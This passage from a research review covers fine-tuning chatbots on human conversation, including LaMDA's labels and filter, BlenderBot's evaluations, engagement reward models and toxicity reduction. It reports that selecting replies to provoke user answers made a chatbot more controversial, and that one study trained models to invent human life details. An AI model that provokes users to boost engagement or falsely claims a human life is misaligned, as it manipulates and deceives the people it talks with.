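where $N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual method is $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. They trained 525 models, covering 35 pairs of weights for each combination of five pre-trained models and three instruction datasets. One dataset was mostly human-written, one had AI-written answers and one was a mixture. The usual setting never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

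That figure overstates the benefit, because picking the best of 35 settings on the same tests used for the comparison will nearly always produce some gain, and in nine of the fifteen combinations the gain was below 5%. But other evidence supports giving the context some weight when replies are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that on data with short replies, prompt weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 were better for long answers. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) counts both the prompt and the reply in full, leaving out only the formatting markers. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this helps mainly when prompts are long and replies brief, or when there are few examples.

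Chat between people looks like a good candidate because its messages are short and often follow a much longer history, which is also human talk worth imitating. But all these experiments used instructions and answers, so the benefit for conversation is a guess.

### Mixing datasets and knowing when to stop

Developers usually combine several collections, and BlenderBot's developers trained on all four crowdsourced ones. By their count, Wizard of Wikipedia has 194,000 messages, ConvAI2 140,000, Blended Skill Talk 76,000 and Empathetic Dialogues 50,000. If a developer pooled them, 42% of the messages would come from discussions of Wikipedia topics and 11% from conversations about feelings. Developers can correct this imbalance by adjusting how often they sample from each collection, as the ODYSSIM team did.

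The CAiRE team trained its chatbot on PersonaChat first and then on Empathetic Dialogues, because they worried that Empathetic Dialogues alone would limit the topics it could discuss. CAiRE's perplexity on Empathetic Dialogues was 13.3, compared with 19.1 for the best model from the dataset's creators. The two models started from different pre-trained networks, so the order of training may explain little of the difference. Training in sequence also risks the last dataset overwriting what the model learned from the earlier ones.

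The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The team used peak rates for its two larger BlenderBot models of about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in pre-training and between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ in fine-tuning, roughly 10 to 200 times lower. Large steps on a small dataset would quickly move the model away from what it learned on 1.5 billion comments.

They stopped when the models converged, that is, when more training no longer helped. The usual test is to keep some conversations out of training and track the loss on them. If it rises while the loss on the training conversations keeps falling, the model has begun to memorise the training conversations. Small datasets need more passes, and Chatterjee and colleagues went through 1,000 examples five times, 52,000 twice and 150,000 once.

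Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Low learning rates guard against this, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says small batches also help a model fit narrow data while preserving what it learned in pre-training. Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. A developer can later remove the added weights to restore the original model.

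### Which data properties matter

The broadest evidence on choosing data comes from *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers completed 1,059 of 1,070 attempted training runs, using twelve pre-trained models of about 7 billion parameters and ten English datasets. They measured how training changed the models' scores on twelve tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following.

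None of the ten datasets consists of conversations between humans. UltraChat is the closest in form, but two ChatGPT agents wrote its dialogues, and the study kept only the first question and answer of each.

Models gained more from training on datasets for which they had lower perplexity before fine-tuning, and this was the best predictor of improvement. The average length of the examples mattered only modestly. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a test had a correlation of 0.112 with the gain, which could easily be chance, although maths data helped with maths.

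The team fine-tuned three of the pre-trained models on both 1,000 and 20,000 examples and found no consistent advantage for the larger set. The choice of pre-trained model had more influence than the choice of dataset. When the team mapped the fine-tuned models by the probabilities they gave to test material, the models grouped by family and only weakly by training data. LoRA performed similarly to training all the weights, though it was slightly better on open-ended questions and worse on mathematics that needs a lot of reasoning.

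Alpaca and UltraChat, which contain AI-written answers, improved scores more consistently than LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that its creators carefully chose from forums and guides or wrote themselves. This is possibly because AI-written text is easier for another model to predict. GPT-4o also judged two of the tests, and it may give higher scores to answers in a style like its own.

Low perplexity is probably a good sign that a model can absorb a dataset easily, but it doesn't measure whether the dataset is worth absorbing. It would therefore be risky to conclude that a chatbot developer should choose the most predictable conversations. The most predictable reply is often "I don't know", as the early dialogue models showed, and the study didn't test whether people enjoyed talking to the model or what positions it took. The datasets also differ in many ways. The three FLAN sets, made from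 older question-answering tasks, lowered most scores, and one of them averages only 22 words per example.

### What a label can do in training

Developers use labels to select examples, to condition the reply, to penalise unwanted tokens, and to train a classifier that filters or ranks candidate replies. Only the classifier has to run when the model talks to a user.

Selecting training examples by their labels is the simplest method because the loss stays the same. If 1,000 examples often do as well as 20,000, the selection can be strict. But the model gets no training signal about what was wrong with the rejected replies, and no examples of situations that appeared only in rejected conversations.

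Conditioning means putting the label into the context, as developers do with personas. For tests of BlenderBot, its developers picked a persona at random. A model will use such an input only if it helps to predict the reply. When Roller and colleagues added a retrieved message as a suggestion, models tended to ignore it, because it often had no clear connection to what the person really said next. They fixed this by sometimes replacing the suggestion with the true reply during training. How often they did so gave them a dial between a model that copies the suggestion and one that ignores it. (They also had preliminary success in using this method to control the number of gendered words.)

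The opposite failure is to copy the label into the conversation. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) had pairs of models play characters, each with a short biography, and looked for rare words from a character's biography in that character's lines. Before fine-tuning, 41% to 42% of the dialogues contained at least one such word. Fine-tuning on film dialogue brought this below 5%. The rate in the human-written film scripts was 5.8%.

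An AI judge also tried to pick each speaker's biography from three options. It was right 94% to 97% of the time before the dialogue models were fine-tuned and 67% to 85% afterwards, which means that much of what had looked like character was the models quoting their biographies.

When the training examples included the partner's biography as well as the model's own, copying fell further, from 3.8% to 3.0% of dialogues, and the vocabulary became more varied. PersonaChat's collectors hid each worker's persona from the other, as in the setup with slightly more copying. The copying measure misses paraphrases, and all the fine-tuned models came from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so differences this small may not carry over to other models.

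Unlikelihood training changes the loss itself. The ordinary loss can only raise the probability of what a person wrote. Unlikelihood training adds a term that lowers the probability of a set of unwanted tokens $C_t$ at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{c \in C_t}\log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

An unwanted token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty term, while one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11. The developer multiplies this term by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the ordinary loss.

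Roller and colleagues labelled their model's output without human annotators, by keeping a running count of the word sequences it produced and penalising the ones it used more often than people do. This targets stock phrases directly, but they call their first results inconclusive. The method is better suited to overused phrases, which consist of particular tokens, than to cruelty, because a cruel reply may consist entirely of harmless words.

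A classifier can judge a whole reply, and it may share a network with the generator. CAiRE's training summed three losses: the usual loss on the reply, one for telling the true reply from a random one, and one for identifying the speaker's emotion out of 32. The model classified the emotion correctly 51.6% of the time. CAiRE used the emotion labels only to train the network. Google's LaMDA went further and used its classifiers to choose the reply the user saw.

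### LaMDA

The LaMDA paper is probably the fullest published account of a dialogue model built around human labels. The largest model had 137 billion parameters, and half of its pre-training data was dialogue from public forums.

Thoppilan and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to talk to LaMDA about anything they liked. The quality data came to 6,400 of these human-model dialogues, each of 14 to 30 turns, with 121,000 turns in total. (A summary table in the paper gives 61,000, which may count only the model's turns.)

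Other crowdworkers labelled each of the model's replies "yes", "no" or "maybe" on up to three points, in a fixed order:

- The reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. Unless a worker answered "yes", the other two labels automatically became "no".
- The reply is specific if it belongs to this conversation. "Me too" in answer to "I love Eurovision" fails, because it would fit almost anywhere. Without a "yes" here, the reply also couldn't count as interesting.
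- The reply is interesting if it is, for example, witty or unexpected.

Five people labelled each reply, and at least three had to answer "yes". The cascade prevents a model from earning credit for colourful nonsense. Judging sense alone would have been just as bad, because bland replies can score well. An earlier team at Google found that a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness.

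To collect safety data, people held another 8,000 dialogues with the model, containing 48,000 turns. They talked naturally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke unsafe replies in the rest. Three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of rules about harm, unfair treatment of groups and misinformation. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them saw no violation. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe. Under the rules, a safe reply also could not take a position for or against a political party or candidate.

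The team trained one network both to write replies and to rate them. The loss covered the reply in the writing examples. Each rating example consisted of the context, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible" and a rating of 0 or 1, and the loss covered only the rating. Rating a candidate reply took little extra computation because the network had already processed nearly all the necessary text while writing the reply.

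In conversation, LaMDA generated several candidates and discarded those with a predicted safety below a threshold. It then ranked the others by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Three invented candidates illustrate the scoring. A bland one with probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 scores 3.10. A witty but confusing one with 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90 scores 3.65. A third with 0.85, 0.90 and 0.40 wins with 3.85. The triple weight on sensibleness stops a lively reply from winning if it makes too little sense.

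The team also used the judging part to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the generator on the best 800,000. The generator therefore learned mostly from forum posts written by people, which were selected using labels from human-model conversations.

A further round of training taught LaMDA to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The training data came from crowdworkers, who had looked up the claims in the model's replies and rewritten them.

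| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion parameters | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| Pre-trained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| Quality and safety training only, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
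| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

All figures are percentages of replies. "Grounded" is the share of replies making factual claims in which a known source supports those claims.

The smallest LaMDA beat the largest pre-trained model on every measure here except groundedness. Size helped most with making sense and getting facts right. After the extra training, size made little difference to safety. The models with 2 billion and 137 billion parameters differed by only 1.4 points, which could be chance with 1,458 test replies per model.

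The largest model was also rated more interesting than the crowdworkers who wrote replies for comparison. Thoppilan and colleagues caution that those workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting.

The published examples are more mixed than the averages. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the pre-trained model suggested sending them to war, while LaMDA talked about bad luck and mental illness and suggested offering help. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the pre-trained model hedged and LaMDA said yes, so the safety training hadn't made it neutral about everything. But when a user wrote "I am feeling depressed", the pre-trained model suggested a walk, a friend and, if those didn't help, a psychiatrist, while LaMDA recommended a stand-up comedy show. The team selected these examples, so they don't show how common either kind of change was.

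The team also tested role-play by starting a conversation with a line or two in character. After one greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, the pre-trained model stayed in role in 85% of its replies and LaMDA in 91%, so the ability to play a role came mostly from pre-training. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on helpfulness, raising the share of helpful replies from 18% to 65%.

### The generator and the filter

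LaMDA's results don't show how much the generator itself improved. The version with quality and safety training has both a retrained generator and a new way of choosing among candidates, and Thoppilan and colleagues never test the two separately. The pre-trained model also chose among 16 candidates, but by likelihood and length.

A rough calculation shows how much the filter could have done alone. The largest pre-trained model gave unsafe replies 12% of the time. Suppose that 12% of the candidates were unsafe in every conversation, and that a filter removed a share $c$ of these and none of the safe ones. The unsafe share of what remains is

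$$\frac{0.12\,(1-c)}{0.88 + 0.12\,(1-c)}.$$

Reaching the 5.4% measured after quality and safety training requires $c$ to be only about 0.58, so a mediocre filter could account for the whole safety gain with no change to the generator. In practice, the filter would have to be better than this, because unsafe candidates cluster in difficult conversations, where there may be few safe alternatives.

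BlenderBot is evidence that generators can improve too. Roller and colleagues found that fine-tuning the small model on the four crowdsourced collections, with no filter, cut the share of its replies flagged as unsafe from 12.1% to 1.6% in friendly chats and from 17.8% to 9.5% in Reddit threads. The drop was proportionally much smaller in the Reddit threads, where the other speakers were unpleasant.

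Separating the effects of LaMDA's new generator and its filter would require testing the old and new generators, each with and without the filter. The distinction matters because the filter can be removed and does not change what the generator tends to say. It can only choose from the replies the generator produces. If LaMDA's safety came mostly from the filter, the human labels taught the system much more about recognising bad replies than about not writing them.

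## Measuring whether the model is more engaging

LaMDA's raters labelled one reply at a time, but a conversation can be tiresome even if each reply is interesting. A model may repeat a question, for example, or change the subject whenever the other person gets interested in it. To learn whether people want to keep talking to a model, researchers have to look at whole conversations or at what users do over days and weeks. These measures don't always give the same result, and some depend as much on the decoding method as on fine-tuning.

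### Ratings after a chat

The obvious method is to have people chat with a model and then score it. In the 2018 ConvAI2 competition, judges answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of whole conversations to find out which faults put people off. The starting model was trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between people. It repeated itself, tended to give stock replies and often failed to respond to what its partner had just said. When someone wrote that they were studying law, it answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!"

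The researchers added two kinds of control. One adds a bonus or penalty to the score of each possible next word during decoding. Penalizing word pairs that have already appeared reduces repetition, and favoring rare words makes replies more specific, although too large a bonus produces gibberish. The other conditions the model on labels that a program added to the training replies, such as whether a reply contains a question. The researchers could then request questions in 20% or 70% of turns, for example, without specifying which ones.

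With good settings for repetition, specificity and questions, the model's engagingness scores rose significantly. They matched those of the ConvAI2 winner, which was trained on much more data but lacked these controls.

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) describes several drawbacks of engagingness scores. Some annotators rate more strictly than others. Annotators also judge later models against the first one they saw, so a 3.1 in one paper may not mean the same as a 3.1 in another. Many researchers instead showed annotators two possible next messages and asked which was better. This removes the problem of generous raters, but annotators can't tell from a single message whether a model keeps repeating itself.

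### Comparing whole conversations

In ACUTE-Eval, a method that Li and colleagues proposed, an annotator compares two complete conversations side by side, each between a model and a person. The models' messages appear in colour and the human ones in grey, because the annotator should ignore how entertaining the human partner was. The annotator picks one of the two models and, ideally, gives a short reason. Researchers can reuse old conversations, so they can compare a new model with one that its owner never released.

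If two models are equally engaging, each should win about half of the comparisons. With 140 comparisons, each model's share of wins will usually fall between 42% and 58% by chance. A model therefore has to win close to 60% before the difference is convincing.

The wording of the question also affects how often people agree. Li and colleagues tested 13 versions by showing people the same pair of conversations, one with a human speaker and one with a weak, repetitive model. For engagingness, the question later used for BlenderBot, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", produced 87.5% agreement, compared with 82.5% for "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" For human-likeness, they chose "Which speaker sounds more human?", which produced 76.9% agreement. Asking people to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one,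 produced 86.7% agreement, but "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" produced only 69.6%.

Each wording had only about 20 answers, so one person could change the figure by five points, and the results gave little reason to choose one engagingness question over another. The 17-point gap for interestingness is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers then compared seven models on PersonaChat. The best was a retrieval model pre-trained on Reddit, which lost to human speakers by only 53% to 47%. ACUTE-Eval was not always more sensitive than ratings. Of the nine pairs of models with engagingness ratings, the ratings separated five and ACUTE-Eval only three. ACUTE-Eval separated all nine when the researchers had each model talk to itself.

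In this set-up, called self-chat, the model plays both speakers and people only judge the conversations. This saves paying people to chat, and it ranked six of the seven models in the same order as before. The exception, a model from the company Hugging Face, beat a simple retrieval model 55% of the time in conversations with people but only 26% of the time in self-chat, because its conversations with itself quickly deteriorated. Self-chat can therefore lower a model's score for a weakness that real users would rarely encounter. Li and colleagues recommend it for early experiments, and BlenderBot's developers used it that way.

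### BlenderBot against Meena

Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot mainly with Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had published some of Meena's conversations but not the model. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of BlenderBot. Every conversation began with the person writing "Hi!", had no set topic and lasted at least 14 turns. Annotators then used the two ACUTE-Eval questions for engagingness and human-likeness to compare these conversations with Meena's and with conversations between two people.

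The fine-tuned versions had trained on the four crowdsourced collections, in which people wrote both sides of the conversation. Most versions also had a minimum reply length, which applies only during decoding. BlenderBot used beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search tends to produce short replies because each extra token lowers a reply's probability. The developers therefore prevented the model from ending a reply before 20 tokens.

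| Version of BlenderBot | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned, minimum length | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| The same without conversational fine-tuning | 53 | 56 | 36 |
| The same with fine-tuning but no minimum length | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| The same with fine-tuning, minimum length and unlikelihood training | 64 | 70 | 48 |
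| 9.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned, minimum length | 67 | 66 | 45 |
| 90 million parameters, fine-tuned, minimum length | 61 | 59 | 42 |

All figures are percentages of comparisons won. Meena itself won 28% against people on engagingness.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model's score against Meena fell by 22 points without conversational fine-tuning and by 25 without the minimum length imposed during decoding. Either change alone removed nearly all of its lead. Against human conversations, the score fell by 28 points without the minimum length and by 13 without fine-tuning. The minimum length therefore raised the scores at least as much as fine-tuning on the curated conversations did.

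It is less clear how fine-tuning and the minimum length combine, because Roller and colleagues did not report a version with neither. We can make a rough guess from the odds of winning. The full model's odds against Meena were 3 to 1, after fine-tuning had multiplied them by about 2.7 and the minimum length by 3. If the two effects are independent, a model with neither would have odds of about 0.38 to 1 and win 27% of the time. If they overlap, it would win more often.

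Reply length explains much of the difference in engagingness. Meena's replies averaged 10.4 tokens and people's averaged 18.0, while BlenderBot's averaged 9.5 without a minimum length and 21.3 with one. In self-chat comparisons against no minimum, a minimum of 5 tokens made no real difference (52% to 48%), a minimum of 10 won 68% of the time, and a minimum of 20 won 83%. A minimum of 40 did no better than 20. People also wrote longer messages to the model with longer replies, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3. The developers take this as a sign of interest, but it may partly be imitation, since speakers tend to match each other's length.

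The decoding rule could change which type of model looked better. In self-chat without a minimum length, a retrieval model beat a small generative one 67% to 33%. When the developers added the minimum and repeated the comparison using chats with people, the generative model won 71% to 29%.

Other choices mattered less, or the tests were too small to tell. The 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the 90-million-parameter one 57% to 43% in self-chat, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also won 56% of direct comparisons with the 9.4-billion-parameter model, although the larger model had lower perplexity. Giving the model a persona produced a small gain that could be due to chance.

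The 75% figure from the comparison with Meena is less reliable than the drops from it in other versions of BlenderBot. Meena's partners were Google employees who knew which chatbot they were talking to (some began with "Hi Meena!"), whereas BlenderBot's were crowdworkers. Google had also withheld some toxic conversations. These problems affect the comparisons among BlenderBot's own versions less.

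### The near-tie with people

The best version of BlenderBot won 49% of comparisons with human conversations and lost 51%. Roller and colleagues reject the idea that it had nearly matched human conversation, and say that their test made the model look better than it was.

The conversations were short and shallow. Two strangers who start with "Hi!" and exchange 14 turns mostly talk about jobs, pets and hobbies, which rarely require detailed knowledge. The developers could easily push BlenderBot into factual errors, but crowdworkers seldom did. The model also changed the subject often, which let it avoid going deeper. A version that could look things up in Wikipedia did slightly worse with annotators, probably because the chats seldom required looking anything up and the model sometimes used facts badly.

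An annotator who sees one conversation at a time also can't notice that the model repeats the same phrases across conversations, which a regular user would soon find tiresome. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. BlenderBot also used "Lot of fun" 39 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people used neither.

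Unlikelihood training reduced "Do you have" to 60 uses. Annotators found the resulting model more human than any other version, but no more engaging. It also won less often against Meena than the ordinary model did. The developers think short, separate conversations can't show the benefit. Another possibility is that people enjoy being asked about their hobbies.

To test the effect of length, the team collected 100 conversations of 28 turns, compared the second halves with the shorter chats, and found no significant difference. This weakens the argument somewhat, though a 28-turn conversation still takes place in one sitting. BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens of earlier conversation and kept nothing from one chat to the next, so the serious problems would start when a user returned for another chat.

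The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. The human conversations were between Google employees, who may have known each other. The same BlenderBot model beat crowdworkers' conversations from Blended Skill Talk 56% to 44%, though the difference was not significant, and the employees' conversations beat the crowdworkers' by the same margin. The 49% result also does not establish equality. With 140 to 165 comparisons, as in some of the team's other tests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 41% to 57%.

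### Longer chats and return visits

A company with a popular chatbot can watch what its users do instead of asking them. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, measured engagement on this app in three main ways:

- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in one session.
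- The retry rate is the share of the chatbot's replies for which the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- Retention on day 30 is the share of new users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature, most of which isn't conversation. The team had found that standard conversational datasets made the model bland. This doesn't contradict BlenderBot's results, because they give no figures and users of an app full of fictional characters may want something closer to a novel. It suggests that the best training text depends on what users want.

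The team then trained a much smaller network, called a reward model, on records of users talking to the chatbot. It learned to predict, for example, whether the user would keep chatting after a given reply. As with LaMDA, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies at each turn (four in this case), and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to the chatbot either without a reward model or with one of three versions of it. The table shows the change for each version relative to the group without a reward model.

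| What the reward model learned to predict | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the difference between 25% and 30% may not be. Choosing replies to keep the conversation going made chats much longer but increased return visits only half as much as avoiding replies users disliked. A developer who used conversation length to measure satisfaction would have picked the worst of the three reward models.

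Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by twice as much. Users' star ratings were even less informative. About 84% were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length.

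One of Chai's tests measures the effect of fine-tuning separately from the effect of choosing among candidate replies, which the LaMDA paper did not do. Replacing the novel-trained chatbot with Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, made conversations 16% longer. Adding the reward model to the original chatbot, to choose among candidates, made them 37% longer. Both changes together made them 54% longer, about the sum of the two gains, so choosing among candidates added about twice as much as changing the fine-tuning. The test compares two kinds of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning adds to a pre-trained model.

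### What a user's next message reveals

The content of a user's next message provides information beyond whether the user replied. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used conversations between members of the public and a later version of BlenderBot, with 3.1 million messages from each side. They trained classifiers to predict several signs of a good reply from the model: the user answers at all, the answer has at least 20 words, or the answer sounds joyful and has at least 5 words. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies for each turn, and a classifier picked one.

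Five crowdworkers compared each new reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply, for up to 200 pairs per method:

| Signal used to pick the reply | New reply preferred | Ordinary reply preferred | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| The user answers at all | 32.0 | 33.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| The answer has at least 20 words | 43.0 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
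| The answer is joyful and not very short | 36.5 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

All figures are percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties. GPT-3.5 labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and in a check its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

Picking replies that were likely to get any answer did not increase crowdworkers' preference for the chatbot, and it made the chatbot more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that an annoying remark can be a good way to get one more reply. This may also help explain Chai's results, since a user who stays to argue has less reason to return the next day, but neither team tested that link. Picking replies that were likely to get joyful answers worked better, though it might lead a chatbot to avoid grief or injustice, which people sometimes need to discuss.

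These signals are also hard to predict. The classifiers were right between 60% and 76% of the time on data where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy stayed below 60% for signals based on the rest of the conversation, such as how many more messages the user would send, and the researchers dropped them.

Companies now use such data at a much larger scale and also alter the generator. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that went through 15 generations between July 2024 and April 2025. Developers started from Llama 3.1 and trained it on internal conversations and users' chats, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In seven-day tests on live users, seven of eight new models increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, which presumably mean how many people use the chatbots and how much they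 use them. The rate at which the chatbots broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

Much of the training text came from human-model conversations. We can't credit the gains to fine-tuning alone, because many other things changed between generations. A seven-day test may also miss the long-term effect. At Chai, the relative gain in retention kept growing through the month.

### Sounding human

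Recent academic work has more often measured whether a model sounds like a person than whether people want to talk to it. Earlier results from the version of BlenderBot trained with unlikelihood showed that a change can improve one without improving the other.

Çalık and Akkuş (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, could not find enough good natural human conversations, so they used AI models to generate all of their training text. One Llama 3 model produced questions, and another answered each one twice, first in a warm, chatty style and then in a formal, impersonal one. They fine-tuned three openly available assistant models on 10,884 such pairs using preference optimisation, with the chatty answer marked as preferred. Volunteers, mostly high school students who were not native English speakers, then cast 2,000 votes on which of two answers seemed more human.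 They chose the fine-tuned model's answer about 90% of the time for two of the models and 80% for the third.

The 500 test questions came from the same process as the training data, so the test was close to the training. Volunteers also saw single answers instead of having a conversation. Much of the difference was easy to spot, because the original models' answers often included a disclaimer that they were only language models, while the preferred answers included details of an invented human life. In one training example, the formal answer was that a language model has no personal experiences, and the chatty one included advice from "my grandma". On a standard test of following precise instructions, two of the new versions scored about 9 points lower than the originals, and the third scored 3 points lower.

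*HAL* uses real human conversations to build a score, not as direct training data. The conversations came from transcripts of 557 Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a model and has to say which is which. GPT-5 listed differences between the human and AI speakers, and the researchers reduced the list to 16 traits. They then fitted a weighted sum of these traits to score how human a dialogue appears. On the transcripts, this formula was right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the human judges. The score determined which AI-written dialogues the models learned to prefer.

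For the final test, 69 people in the United States played doctors and chatted with pairs of models that played patients, then said which seemed more human. Over 326 comparisons, the trained version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an overall win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the untrained version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Each model was in just over 200 comparisons, so the gap between the two Qwen versions could be due to chance.

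Brief, casual replies have by far the largest weight in HAL's formula, and 22 of the 55 participants who explained their choices mentioned brevity. Longer replies, however, had made BlenderBot sound more human. The two results are compatible because BlenderBot without a minimum reply length wrote about half as much as people do, whereas recent assistants probably write too much. HAL's participants did not say which model they would rather talk to for a long time, so its results don't show whether the model is more engaging.

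Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of fine-tuning on human conversation, in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 excerpts from meetings and debates between people, although an AI model had tidied the transcripts of the business meetings. The fine-tuned model then continued other conversations for 30 turns, playing all the speakers. The aim was to simulate conversation realistically, including its misunderstandings, evasions and digressions.

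The AI model o4-mini scored each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency and for how well the speakers worked together. Real continuations scored 5.2 and 5.7, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 came close, with 5.3 and 5.7. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 8.2 and 8.6, far too orderly for real conversation. But when o4-mini checked each turn for ten specific faults, it found that the fine-tuned model repeated itself and padded its turns much more than people do. In one simulated meeting, the participants did little but take turns agreeing ("Exactly", "That's right", "Alright").

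The overall scores hid this because too much of one fault can offset too little of another. The repetition finding is fairly solid, since o4-mini's counts correlated well with those of five human annotators (0.61). The correlation for padding was only 0.19, but the annotators hardly agreed with each other about padding either. Kamoi and colleagues also tried penalising words the model had already used, but the repetition persisted.

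## Reducing toxic and biased replies and teaching social norms

Fine-tuning on friendly conversations makes a model less toxic, but how much less depends on the conversation it is continuing. Roller and colleagues compared the smallest BlenderBot's replies before and after fine-tuning, using Reddit threads and friendly ConvAI2 chats between people as the conversations to continue. They checked the replies with the safety classifier and a list of unsafe words, though the list misses offensive replies made up of ordinary words.

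| Who wrote the reply | Reddit, word list | Reddit, classifier | ConvAI2, word list | ConvAI2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9 | 18.5 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 17.8 | 0.10 | 12.1 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

All figures are percentages of replies flagged.

The classifier flagged the model's replies more often in Reddit threads than in chats, by a factor of 1.5 before fine-tuning and six afterwards.

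The weights were the same in both settings, so the difference must come from the earlier messages. Roller and colleagues attribute it to models' tendency to copy their context. The model can have copied few insults word for word. Only 0.6% of the fine-tuned model's replies in Reddit threads contained a listed word, so at least 93% of the flagged replies contained none. More likely, the model picks up a thread's attitude, for example by agreeing with a sneering comment. Some flagged replies may also have been harmless remarks about an ugly subject, which classifiers can misjudge. The fine-tuning conversations contained many polite replies to polite people and very few replies to rude ones.

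### Provoking the model on purpose

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Fine-tuning cut the share of flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0% in Reddit threads and from 8.1% to 1.8% in ConvAI2 chats.

They then had crowdworkers hold 5,784 conversations with various chatbots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. The workers marked whether each reply was unsafe and guessed how many people would object to it. The chatbots answered offensive messages with offensive replies about a third of the time. Inoffensive messages, such as probing questions, were 2.5 times less effective at drawing offensive replies.

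The researchers set aside 180 of these human-model conversations, had each model write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. The fine-tuned BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained only on Reddit. The difference was four replies, so fine-tuning no longer showed a benefit. The test may have slightly disadvantaged BlenderBot, because all the chatbots that workers had provoked in these conversations were versions of it.

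In one test conversation, a user talked about going to the park to take people's things when they weren't looking. BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun. Do you have any pets?" This would have been a good reply in a chat about hobbies, and fine-tuning on such chats makes replies like it more likely.

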